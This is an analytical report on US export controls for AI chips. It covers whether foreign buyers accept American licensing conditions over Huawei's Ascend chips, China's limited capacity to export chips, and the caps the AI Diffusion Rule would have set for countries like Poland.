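# Whether countries choose American AI chips with conditions over Chinese chips without them, and what that means for rules built on chip exports

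## The choice a foreign buyer faces

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. An AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once, where an ordinary processor does a few. Data centres link the chips by the thousand, and people in the field call the resulting capacity "compute", whether the customer owns or rents it. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips. The US government attaches conditions to their sale abroad, and some people in AI policy hope to use those conditions to influence how other countries develop AI. That can only work if buyers want the chips enough to accept the conditions. Buyers who don't can look elsewhere, at present mostly to China, where the leading supplier is Huawei with its Ascend chips.

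Very few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its designs. US rules bar Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made in foreign factories such as TSMC's, and the United States and its allies also keep Chinese factories from buying the machines they would need to catch up. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Programmers have also tuned much AI software to Nvidia's products, so a buyer who switches to another supplier must rewrite and retest code.

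### How American rules reach a sale between two other countries

If a server maker in Taiwan sells a rack of Nvidia chips to a data-centre company in Malaysia, American law covers the sale even though neither company is American and the goods never pass through the United States.

The reason is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, claims jurisdiction over the goods themselves. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, an item of US origin remains subject to them wherever it goes. A foreign product is also covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually a quarter. For AI chips, the important provision is the foreign direct product rule, which covers items made abroad with certain American technology or software, or with major equipment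 derived from them. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, so the rule covers advanced chips made in Taiwan. BIS extended the AI-chip version of the rule to every destination in January 2025, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). BIS kept that worldwide reach when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

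Whether a sale subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on the type of item, the country it is going to, who will use it and for what. BIS's *What is a reexport?*, a guide for foreign companies, calls a shipment from one foreign country to another a "reexport", and warns that a company that ignores a licence requirement risks civil penalties and losing its eligibility to receive American exports. Losing that eligibility is probably the worse threat for a data-centre business, which has to keep buying new chips.

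The answer for the Malaysian company changed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. This interim rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, in addition to the countries on several older control lists. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the new requirement for those five countries if the exporter reports the sale. In the same document, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that it had never enforced. An ordinary buyer in a country outside all these lists now needs no licence, though it still has to watch who its customers are.

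### What a buyer may have to accept

The basic condition is that the exporter must apply for a licence. The buyer waits while BIS either weighs the case on its merits or starts from a presumption of refusal. A licence can also cap the quantity sold. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, allowed sales to China, under licence, of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, but limited shipments of each product to half the number sold to customers in the United States.

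A data-centre company that expects to buy repeatedly might prefer to seek approval once, as a vetted operator. BIS created this status, the Data Center Validated End User, in an October 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024). The applicant submits a list of its current and potential customers, its security plans, a description of its network and suppliers, and details of any dealings with organisations on US blacklists. It agrees to on-site reviews by American officials and reports to BIS twice a year. The reviewing agencies also consider whether the host country has given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology, so one company's application can lead to negotiations between governments.

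Other conditions limit whom the buyer may serve. Since November 2023 the licence requirement has applied to companies with headquarters in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, sets out the history. But Chinese firms that could not buy the chips could still rent them over the internet, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity remotely fell outside the regulations, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows this large gap by requiring a licence, anywhere in the world, for chips that the parties know will go into a data centre supplying Chinese-headquartered firms with more than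 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of arithmetic speed. The January rule on sales to China covered chips rated below 21,000 units each, so it would take at least about 570 of those to reach the threshold, which is a small cluster by current standards. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a shopper or a social media user sees next.

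The 2024 programme also sets conditions for the site. It requires physical access controls, round-the-clock monitoring, cybersecurity to American standards and vetting of staff. The operator must also show that no "prohibited vendors" are in its supply chain. For a telecoms company with years of Huawei equipment in its network, meeting that condition could cost more than meeting all the others. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory must also test the chips before shipment to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter stated.

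Several proposals for future rules include location checks. A chip, or software running with it, would give the seller technical evidence that the chip is still in the intended country.

### The comparison

A buyer who weighs all this against the alternative is, in effect, asking whether the following holds:

$$V_g - P_g - C - K \;\geq\; V_a - P_a - R_a$$

The left side describes governed chips, which are sold under conditions that the seller's government can enforce. The right side describes the buyer's outside option, which is the best it can do if it refuses them.

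- $V_g$ is the value to the buyer of what it can do with the governed chips, including the software that runs on them and how soon they arrive.
- $P_g$ is their price, with power and upkeep.
- $C$ is the cost of the conditions: paperwork, delay, customers turned away, equipment replaced, and whatever a government feels it gives up by letting foreign officials inspect a data centre on its soil.
- $K$ is the expected loss from a cut-off, which is the chance that the seller's government later stops supply or tightens the terms, multiplied by the damage if it does.
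- $V_a$ is the value of the alternative, which may be Chinese chips but may also be rented compute, older chips or no project at all.
- $P_a$ is the price of that alternative, after any subsidy.
- $R_a$ is the expected loss from the alternative's own risks, such as late delivery, poor software or trouble with Washington.

Economists call this kind of requirement a participation constraint, meaning that the buyer signs only if signing leaves it at least as well off as refusing. All seven quantities are the buyer's own estimates, and an exporter can misjudge them badly.

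The conditions are less of a burden than the length of the list suggests if the buyer would have taken many of the measures anyway. Any serious cloud company has guards and access logs, and BIS presented vetted status as a way to get chips quickly and reliably, which offsets some of the burden. The risk of a cut-off is larger than the text of any one licence suggests, because the terms can change after the buyer has paid. BIS put its November 2026 rule on public display on the 16th and brought it into force on the 19th. Data centres already supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese firms have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". A company that built its business on those customers did so when BIS's published position was that remote access needed no licence.

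The US government can also make the alternative riskier. In the November rule, BIS says that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system.

### Why "ungoverned" is a relative word

The Chinese government does not attach conditions of this sort to Chinese chips, but the chips still carry legal risk, some of it from Washington. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, reasoning that their makers had very probably used American technology, software or machinery, which would bring the chips under the foreign direct product rule. Crowell & Moring read the controls as applying to people of any nationality anywhere, even if the transaction had no other American connection. Lionel Lim (2025) reported in Fortune, in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*, that Washington then softened its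 public statement, dropping a reference to use "anywhere in the world" and saying that it was only alerting industry to the risks.

The guidance is still awkward for users. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS advises anyone dealing with such chips to verify that the designer was authorised to send its production technology to the factory, and that the factory shipped the finished chip legally. A data-centre manager in Cairo or Jakarta would probably struggle to check either. There is reason to doubt the chips' legality, since by McGuire's account TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside the chips, in 2023 and 2024.

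Buyers are also under pressure from China, whose commerce ministry responded to the guidance by threatening legal consequences for any organisation or individual that helps carry out the American measures. A company that turns down Ascend chips and cites BIS as its reason could in principle face those consequences.

### Preference, tolerance and the lack of an alternative

A telecoms company that buys Nvidia chips under a licence with conditions may simply prefer American chips, meaning it would choose them over Ascend chips if neither came with conditions. It may dislike the conditions but tolerate them, turning down a firm Chinese offer because the American chips' extra value outweighs the irritation. Or it may lack an alternative because no one else could have delivered comparable chips that year, in which case it would have accepted almost any terms.

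The purchase looks the same in all three cases. Economists use the term revealed preference when they infer a buyer's ranking of options from what it buys, but they need to know what else the buyer could have bought. If Huawei had nothing to sell, a sale by Nvidia shows only that the buyer preferred chips with conditions to no chips. This matters for rules built on chip exports, since compliance that depends on a shortage of Chinese chips will last about as long as the shortage. If a buyer accepts the conditions despite a real rival offer, that is much better evidence that its compliance will last.

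Purchases from China are just as ambiguous. A company that buys Ascend chips may have rejected the American conditions, or accepted them and then waited a year for a licence that never came. It may also be buying from both sides to avoid depending on either. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the competing offer was, how many chips it covered and when they would have arrived.

A country's choice is also hard to define because its ministries, telecoms companies and cloud firms do the buying, and they can rank the same options differently. A ministry may care most about control over its data and its relations with two great powers. A telecoms operator with Huawei engineers already on site would find it easier to add Huawei servers and harder to exclude them. A cloud firm considers what its tenants want, and if many of them are Chinese, the bar on users hurts the firm more than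 it hurts the ministry. American rules also treat buyers in the same country differently. In Malaysia, an American cloud company can now import chips without the licence that its local competitor needs. Even a single government can be divided. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that Ascend chips would power a national AI system, and the minister's office later retracted the remarks. Huawei told Fortune that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

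### Two claims about what buyers will do

BIS has two conflicting aims. In the press release for the November rule, BIS (2026) described the United States as committed to promoting global adoption of American technology while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten US security. How much these aims conflict depends on how buyers respond, and there are two opposed views on that.

The first is that conditions drive buyers to China. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, cited the Malaysian speech as a justification for repealing the Diffusion Rule. The government's stated reasons for repeal included a related diplomatic concern, quoted at the time by the risk-data company Kharon, that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a longer-run argument that the controls are a "failure" that has cost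 American companies billions in sales and pushed China to develop its own chips and chipmaking equipment. He was mainly discussing sales to China, but the reasoning also applies to other countries. Each buyer who goes to Huawei helps pay for its next generation of chips and trains engineers on its software, which raises $V_a$ for the next buyer. Nvidia gains if governments believe this argument, but it could still be true, and data on today's market alone would not refute it.

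The second view is that buyers will accept conditions because the chips are better. McGuire supplies much of the evidence, though in an argument about exports to China. McGuire projected from the two companies' published plans that the fivefold gap in power would grow to seventeenfold by the second half of 2027. McGuire also found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. If American chips are that far ahead, buyers would probably accept many conditions before switching to Chinese ones.

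But a lack of alternatives explains these facts at least as well as tolerance of American conditions does. McGuire himself says the data centres are missing because Chinese companies could not get enough chips. And a buyer who wants to run a modest model in the national language may not need the fastest chip. That buyer would care less about the performance gap than about whether Huawei can deliver chips that work.

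## What China can sell abroad, and whose chips the world runs

Huawei can make AI chips that work, but hardly any seem to have left China so far. Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said in remarks published in October 2026 that Huawei was far from meeting Chinese demand and had no plan for a full expansion abroad. He added that a few countries badly needed its Ascend chips, and that Huawei had run tests for them and supplied some, in very small quantities. The report of his remarks on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达 中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026), names no buyer.

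### What the chips can do

AI companies use chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over huge amounts of data, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. It often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a processor and its memory, because the chip has to keep rereading the model as it generates an answer.

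Huawei's main product of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two older 910B chips in one package. It entered mass production early that year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who found that the 910C delivered about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

Huawei's 950 series comes in two versions with the same processor. According to the research group Epoch AI, the 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory and bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, which suits the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes and 4 terabytes a second, and Huawei aims it at training and heavier inference. Its bandwidth is still lower than that of Nvidia's H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100. Both versions perform up to 1,000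 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and twice as many on 4-bit numbers, according to Converge Digest. The planned 960 should double those speeds.

McGuire noticed that Huawei's planned 950 scores lower than the older 910C on total processing performance, the measure that American regulators use. McGuire suggested that Chinese factories might be struggling and that Taiwan's TSMC might have made most of the silicon in the earlier chips. This could be right, but the measure also exaggerates the decline. It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score. AI models mostly use floating-point numbers, which can hold both very large and very small values. The 950 has built-in support for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C lacked. The 950 may therefore be the better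 chip for a company that mainly runs finished models, which tolerate short numbers well.

Even so, the 950 is far behind. It rates about 8,000 units under the regulators' formula, well under half the 21,000-unit ceiling below which Washington now considers licensing sales of American chips to China itself.

### Software and price

Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, has been the default for AI developers for years. Huawei's counterpart is CANN. Huawei (2026) announced in a press release that it had made all of CANN open source and that CANN works with popular tools such as PyTorch, which researchers use to write most models, and vLLM, which runs finished models for users. A developer who stays within those tools might never write CUDA or CANN code directly.

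DeepSeek has made switching easier still. On 30 September 2026 it published software components that let programmers use the same Python commands on Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* ("Huawei Doesn't Have Enough AI Chips to Sell", 2026). Engineers still have to tune each model for speed and check that it runs stably, Huxiu notes, but other teams can now reuse much of that work.

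This would most help a foreign ministry that wants to run an existing open model, since someone in China has probably already adapted the model to Ascend. It would be least useful to a laboratory that wants to train a new model at large scale. Leading Chinese laboratories still rely mainly on Nvidia chips for training, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. If DeepSeek has not fully moved its training to Ascend even with help from Huawei's engineers, a university in Jakarta would find the move harder.

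The chips aren't especially cheap either. Huxiu, citing Reuters, put the asking price of a 950DT card at more than 250,000 yuan (roughly $37,000) in September 2026, up 20 to 50 percent in two months. The Straits Times put the increase at 60 percent. A 950PR card had gone from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. These are quotes to Chinese customers, and a foreign government might get a subsidised price. The two cards share a processor, so most of the 170,000 yuan difference between them presumably reflects the 950DT's faster memory, which is one of the things Huawei finds hardest to get.

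### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei is trying to catch up with Nvidia by joining more chips together. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many. Each chip computes its part, sends the result to the others and waits for theirs. Adding chips increases total computing power, but the chips also spend more time waiting, which on an ordinary network can cancel much of the gain.

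Huawei therefore developed a very fast connection, called UnifiedBus in English and Lingqu in Chinese, to link large numbers of chips into what it calls a SuperPoD or supernode, which programmers can treat as one machine. In a 2025 speech covered by Verdict, Xu said the purpose was to meet demand for computing with the manufacturing processes available to mainland China. The 910C version links 384 chips, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported a plan to link 15,488 in the next model, the Atlas 960.

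According to Converge Digest, Xu claimed that the Atlas 950 has 6.7 times the computing power and 15 times the memory of Nvidia's NVL144 system. The comparison favors Huawei because its machine is much larger. It uses about 114 times as many chips as the NVL144, which has 72 (the 144 counts pieces of silicon, two to a chip). By Huawei's own figures, each Ascend chip therefore has about one seventeenth of the computing power of its Nvidia rival. That happens to match the gap McGuire projected for late 2027.

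This also increases the buyer's electricity use. Chinese factories make these chips with a process that Nvidia last used in 2020, and older processes take more energy for each operation. The links between chips also use power, because every optical connection needs a module at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. Huxiu reports that for the 960 system, Huawei replaced 48,000 conventional modules with 5,500 of a new kind and cut power use by more than 550 kilowatts. The conventional design would therefore have used at least 550 kilowatts to move data between chips, or about 4.8 million kilowatt-hours over a year of continuous running.

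China has plenty of electricity, so Chinese customers can often afford the extra power that Chinese chips use. It would be a bigger problem for a buyer in a country where power is expensive or unreliable, and that buyer would also need a bigger building and more cooling. The price of the alternative, $P_a$ in the earlier comparison, is therefore higher than the price of the chips alone.

### How many chips Huawei can make

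Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of two. McGuire lists the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 AI chips for all of China and reports of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. For 2026, his middle scenario assumes a million Huawei chips, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, and his high scenario assumes two million.

Huawei's own statements allow a rough check of McGuire's scenarios. In September 2025 Xu said the company had deployed more than 300 of its 910C supernodes, and a year later the figure was more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each contains 384 chips, the increase represents about 270,000 chips. This estimate is uncertain because Huawei also sells Ascend chips in smaller servers and some supernodes may not be full, but it fits McGuire's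 middle scenario better than his high one.

A shortage of chipmaking tools is one of two shortages that limit China's chip output. Printing the finest circuits onto silicon requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and US and allied export controls keep those machines out of China. Huxiu reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, acknowledged in September 2026 that Chinese factories still depend on older deep-ultraviolet machines and cannot keep up with demand for advanced chips. Huawei's phones also compete with its AI chips for the same production lines.

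High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. It is a stack of memory chips beside the processor, and an AI chip is close to useless without it. US rules have cut Huawei off from the latest products of the three main suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. According to McGuire, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million processor dies but would have enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Huawei designed its own memory for the 950 series, though it has given few details about production.

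Meanwhile Chinese customers want everything Huawei makes. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, nearly a third of all the 950s in McGuire's middle scenario for 2026. The telecoms operator China Mobile has ordered more than 72,000 Ascend cards for 11.7 billion yuan in two rounds, according to CFi.CN's *华为昇腾超节点规模商用 国产算力进入系统级优化时代* (2026), which summarises brokerage research. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that even this older chip was sold out. Part of this demand comes from Beijing's pressure on Chinese companies to buy at home, but it still leaves fewer chips for foreign buyers.

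### Is Huawei catching up?

McGuire concludes that Huawei is falling further behind. Even in his high scenario, Huawei's chips provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In the middle scenario, the figure drops to 1 percent by 2027.

Others rate Huawei's chips more highly. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, argues that "the effective gap is narrowing" because Huawei is improving packaging, networking and software together. Xu says Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the data Huawei can collect. Huawei has also brought forward its next chip, the 960, by nine months, according to Cooter (2026) in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, which puts the first version in early 2027. McGuire had expected no Huawei chip to beat the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

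These claims conflict with McGuire's less than they seem to. Xu's market share largely reflects Nvidia's absence, since Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Chan may well be right about whole systems, but better networking gets more work out of the chips Huawei has without adding to their number, and foreign buyers are short of chips. Neither Chan's argument nor Xu's remarks give much reason to doubt McGuire on quantity. The earlier date for the 960 counts against McGuire's timetable, if Huawei meets it. Huawei has been slower with the 950DT, which it originally planned for late 2026 and now expects to supply in volume around the turn of the year.

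McGuire was arguing for keeping export controls, and his forecast depends on two companies' published plans, so the percentages may be wrong. They would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change what the forecast implies for exports. If Huawei set aside a tenth of the million chips in McGuire's middle scenario for foreign customers, those 100,000 chips would match the computing power of about 20,000 of Nvidia's best, which he estimates are five times as powerful. By comparison, the United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 GB300s, each of which combines two top Nvidia processors.

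Still, 100,000 Ascend chips would be enough for many small national projects. McGuire thinks China is unlikely to send scarce chips abroad at all, but may be underestimating the political incentive to do so. Huawei leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology, and Beijing could send a few thousand chips to a country where it wants influence, even if a customer at home had to wait.

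### Huawei's attempts to sell abroad

Huawei's sales efforts so far look consistent with wanting foreign customers but having little to sell them. In 2025 it made small offers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but none is known to have led to a completed sale. In 2026 it pursued projects in Egypt and Malaysia, where its bids drew American responses.

In June 2026 Mark Chen, the head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America, said the company was studying whether to run its newest Ascend chips in its services there. He gave no timeline and described the 950 series as still at an early stage in China, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). A few weeks later, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) reported that Huawei was preparing a South Korean launch for the last quarter of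 the year. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put its plans to sell AI chips worldwide on hold.

Xu's remark about very small supplies is thus the best evidence of any completed export by December 2026. "Supplied" could mean a commercial sale or a few trial machines, and Xu gave no quantity. Xu had reason to suggest that foreigners want the chips, but also to protect any buyers from attention in Washington. Some Ascend chips have probably reached foreign users, but no large foreign purchase is publicly known.

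China can rent computing power to foreign customers more easily than it can ship them chips. In November 2026 Huawei and several Chinese partners opened a 1-billion-yuan cluster of 950DT chips in a southern coastal city to serve customers abroad, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian account of a South China Morning Post report. At September's prices that budget would buy at most 4,000 cards, even if none of it were spent on the building. On 30 November Huawei's cloud division opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers generally, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes, which addresses a common complaint that Ascend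 chips are unreliable. TechNode did not name any customers or say where the data centres are.

Renting out chips that stay in China lets Huawei serve a foreign customer one month and a Chinese one the next, which it cannot do with chips it has shipped abroad. Renting also spares the customer most of the upfront cost and the wait for a data centre to be built. But it does not help governments that want their data and computers on their own soil, and those governments are among the most likely to object to American conditions.

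### The American warning about Ascend chips

A foreign buyer who does find Ascend chips for sale has to consider BIS's guidance of May 2025. Because American technology probably went into the chips, BIS sees a "high probability" that exporting or transferring them, or the technology behind them, required its authorisation. Unless someone obtained that authorisation, BIS considers it likely that the chips' design or production broke the rules. A long-standing provision, General Prohibition 10, forbids people to buy, sell, use, finance or service an item if they know that a violation of the export rules has occurred in connection with it. By publishing its view, BIS made it harder for anyone to plead ignorance.

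Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* lists the 910B, 910C and 910D as the chips covered. The original Ascend 910 was not included because Huawei bought it lawfully from TSMC before US restrictions took effect. Penalties can include fines, loss of the right to receive American exports, and prison.

Lim reported that Beijing complained the move undermined a trade truce the two countries had reached in Geneva that month. Dropping "anywhere in the world" from the announcement made it less provocative but left the underlying prohibition in place, and BIS can still apply that prohibition to a foreign company.

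Coverage of Huawei's foreign efforts in 2026 mentions no overseas company that BIS has punished for using Ascend chips. This is weak evidence of BIS's intentions, because there seem to be very few overseas users to punish, and export investigations can run for years before becoming public. It's also unclear how BIS would treat a customer who only rents time on Ascend chips in China.

The guidance probably matters most to companies that need other American goods. An airline or a large bank has much more to lose from being unable to buy American equipment than a defence ministry already under US sanctions. A cautious company may turn Huawei down because of legal risk rather than its opinion of the chips, and it is hard to tell that apart from a preference for Nvidia.

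### Whose chips the world runs

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), from Oxford, is the best-known attempt to map AI compute by country. It covers how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supplied the chips. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. If a Chinese cloud company runs Nvidia chips in Singapore, for instance, the compute is Singaporean by location, Chinese by ownership and American by chip.

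In a census reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, researchers counted the cloud regions of nine public cloud providers that together have about 70 percent of the world market. A cloud region is a cluster of large data centres that a provider links together. Three of the providers are American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three are European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). They had 225 regions, and 132 of these, in 33 countries, offered AI accelerators. Of those countries, 24 had chips suited to training, and the other nine had only chips for inference. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

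Nvidia made most of the accelerators. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries passed the strictest test of ownership, which requires local companies to own the data centres as well as host them.

This agrees with McGuire, who found no evidence of a large Chinese-owned and Chinese-operated AI cluster outside China. It also shows that most countries had no AI region from any of the nine providers. For a buyer in one of those countries, refusing American terms may mean renting from another country or doing without, rather than buying from Huawei.

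The census is a limited measure of how much compute each side supplies, because it counts a region with a few hundred accelerators the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out smaller local cloud companies and the chips that governments, universities and private firms run for themselves. It would miss a national AI system running on Ascend chips in a government building, which is the sort of project Huawei has been pursuing.

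The census records what providers installed while Huawei had almost nothing to export, so Nvidia's dominance may owe as much to the lack of an alternative as to buyers' preference. If Huawei's output grows enough to make firm rival offers common and the census results barely change, that would be good evidence that buyers prefer American chips even with conditions attached.

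## The AI Diffusion Rule and the American AI Exports Program

In January 2025, in its last full week, the Biden administration published a plan to ration advanced AI chips to most of the world. In July the Trump administration, which had already dropped that plan, ordered a programme to promote American AI abroad. Both administrations wanted other countries to run AI on American technology and wanted to keep the best chips from China, but they disagreed about how much restriction foreign buyers would accept.

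### How the Diffusion Rule divided the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. Earlier controls had mainly targeted China and a limited set of other countries. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the rule might be the most ambitious use of technology as a tool of statecraft in modern times.

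BIS gave the most favourable terms to eighteen allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS kept its strict controls on China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, were in a middle group subject to caps, which included Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel. Ten European Union member states were among the allies, and the other seventeen were in the middle group.

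BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips, and it wanted those clusters and the finished models to stay in places with a low risk of theft or diversion to China. The rule therefore also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who obtains them can copy. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for countries in the middle group. American and allied companies could still keep such weights in their own data centres in those countries if they met security requirements. BIS put no new limits on using the models over the internet, so a Polish bank could still have paid for access to the best American model.

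The conditions on allies also restricted what customers in the middle group could rent. A German data-centre company that bought chips without a licence had to certify that it would get BIS's permission before renting a Polish customer enough computing power to train a model above that threshold.

### What Poland could have bought

BIS set the caps in units of total processing performance (trillions of operations a second times the bits in each number). By Nvidia's specifications an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it rates

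$$989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800.$$

A middle-group country could have up to 790 million units installed through ordinary licences by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 units each. There were several other ways to buy chips, most of which did not count towards that total.

| How Poland could get chips | Limit in units | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 per buyer per year |
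| Ordinary licences | 790 million for the country through 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, if the Polish government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion for the country through 2027 | 100,000 |
| A vetted Polish data-centre company | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| A vetted American or allied company | 7 percent of its own worldwide AI computing power | Depends on the company |

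Suppose one Polish company had won vetted status and used its full allowance by 2027, and an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s had put 7 percent of them in Poland. Including chips bought under ordinary licences, the country could have had about 440,000 H100s. At around $25,000 each, a commonly quoted price, the chips alone would have cost $11 billion. Twenty Polish universities and firms could also have bought up to 1,700 each a year under the small-order exception, if they bought directly from the exporter and certified that they were within the limit.

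BIS's quarterly limits for vetted national companies all convert to round numbers of H100s (40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and so on), so its analysts probably set them in H100s first. They aimed to keep each company about a year, or one chip generation, behind the clusters that the most advanced models would need.

BIS measured the cap in computing power, so newer chips would have used it up faster. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, is rated at about 36,000 units, so Poland could have bought only about 22,000 of them under ordinary licences. BIS had published limits through 2027 and planned to review them each year. Chips that broke down or left the country would have stopped counting toward the cap.

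### What BIS wanted in return

Poland could get large numbers of chips only if companies accepted vetting. BIS said the national caps were partly meant to encourage companies to do so. An applicant without vetting needed a firm purchase order, and BIS would refuse further applications once licences had used up the country's allocation, which a few early buyers could have done. Vetted companies did not have to compete for that allocation.

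The vetting built on the 2024 programme for data centres, which required guards and cybersecurity standards and banned certain suppliers. BIS also asked applicants to disclose sales to government or military bodies in arms-embargoed countries. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval. American and allied companies could get a single approval covering most of the world, but had to tell BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre. They could put no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

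These terms favoured American cloud companies. A Polish competitor could also apply for vetting, but it would have had to build a compliance department to satisfy a foreign government. An American company could spread the cost of compliance over data centres in dozens of countries. A government that mainly wanted computing power might not have minded this, but one that wanted its own AI industry probably would have.

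The limits were also easy to misread. *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis by the Indian defence research institute IDSA, put a vetted company's 2027 allowance at about 5 million units, or roughly 320 H100s, though it also reproduced BIS's figure of 5 billion. The smaller figure was surely a slip, but a buyer who made the same mistake would have thought the American allowance was a thousand times smaller than it was.

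### The objections

The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states and argued that letting the whole EU buy advanced chips without limits was in America's interest.

Nvidia argued that country caps would push the world towards other technologies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expanded on this argument in February 2025. He wrote that customers in the middle group, which included friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel, now worried about getting enough American technology. He expected them to look for another supplier, most obviously China. Both companies stood to lose sales, and Microsoft also had data centres to fill abroad.

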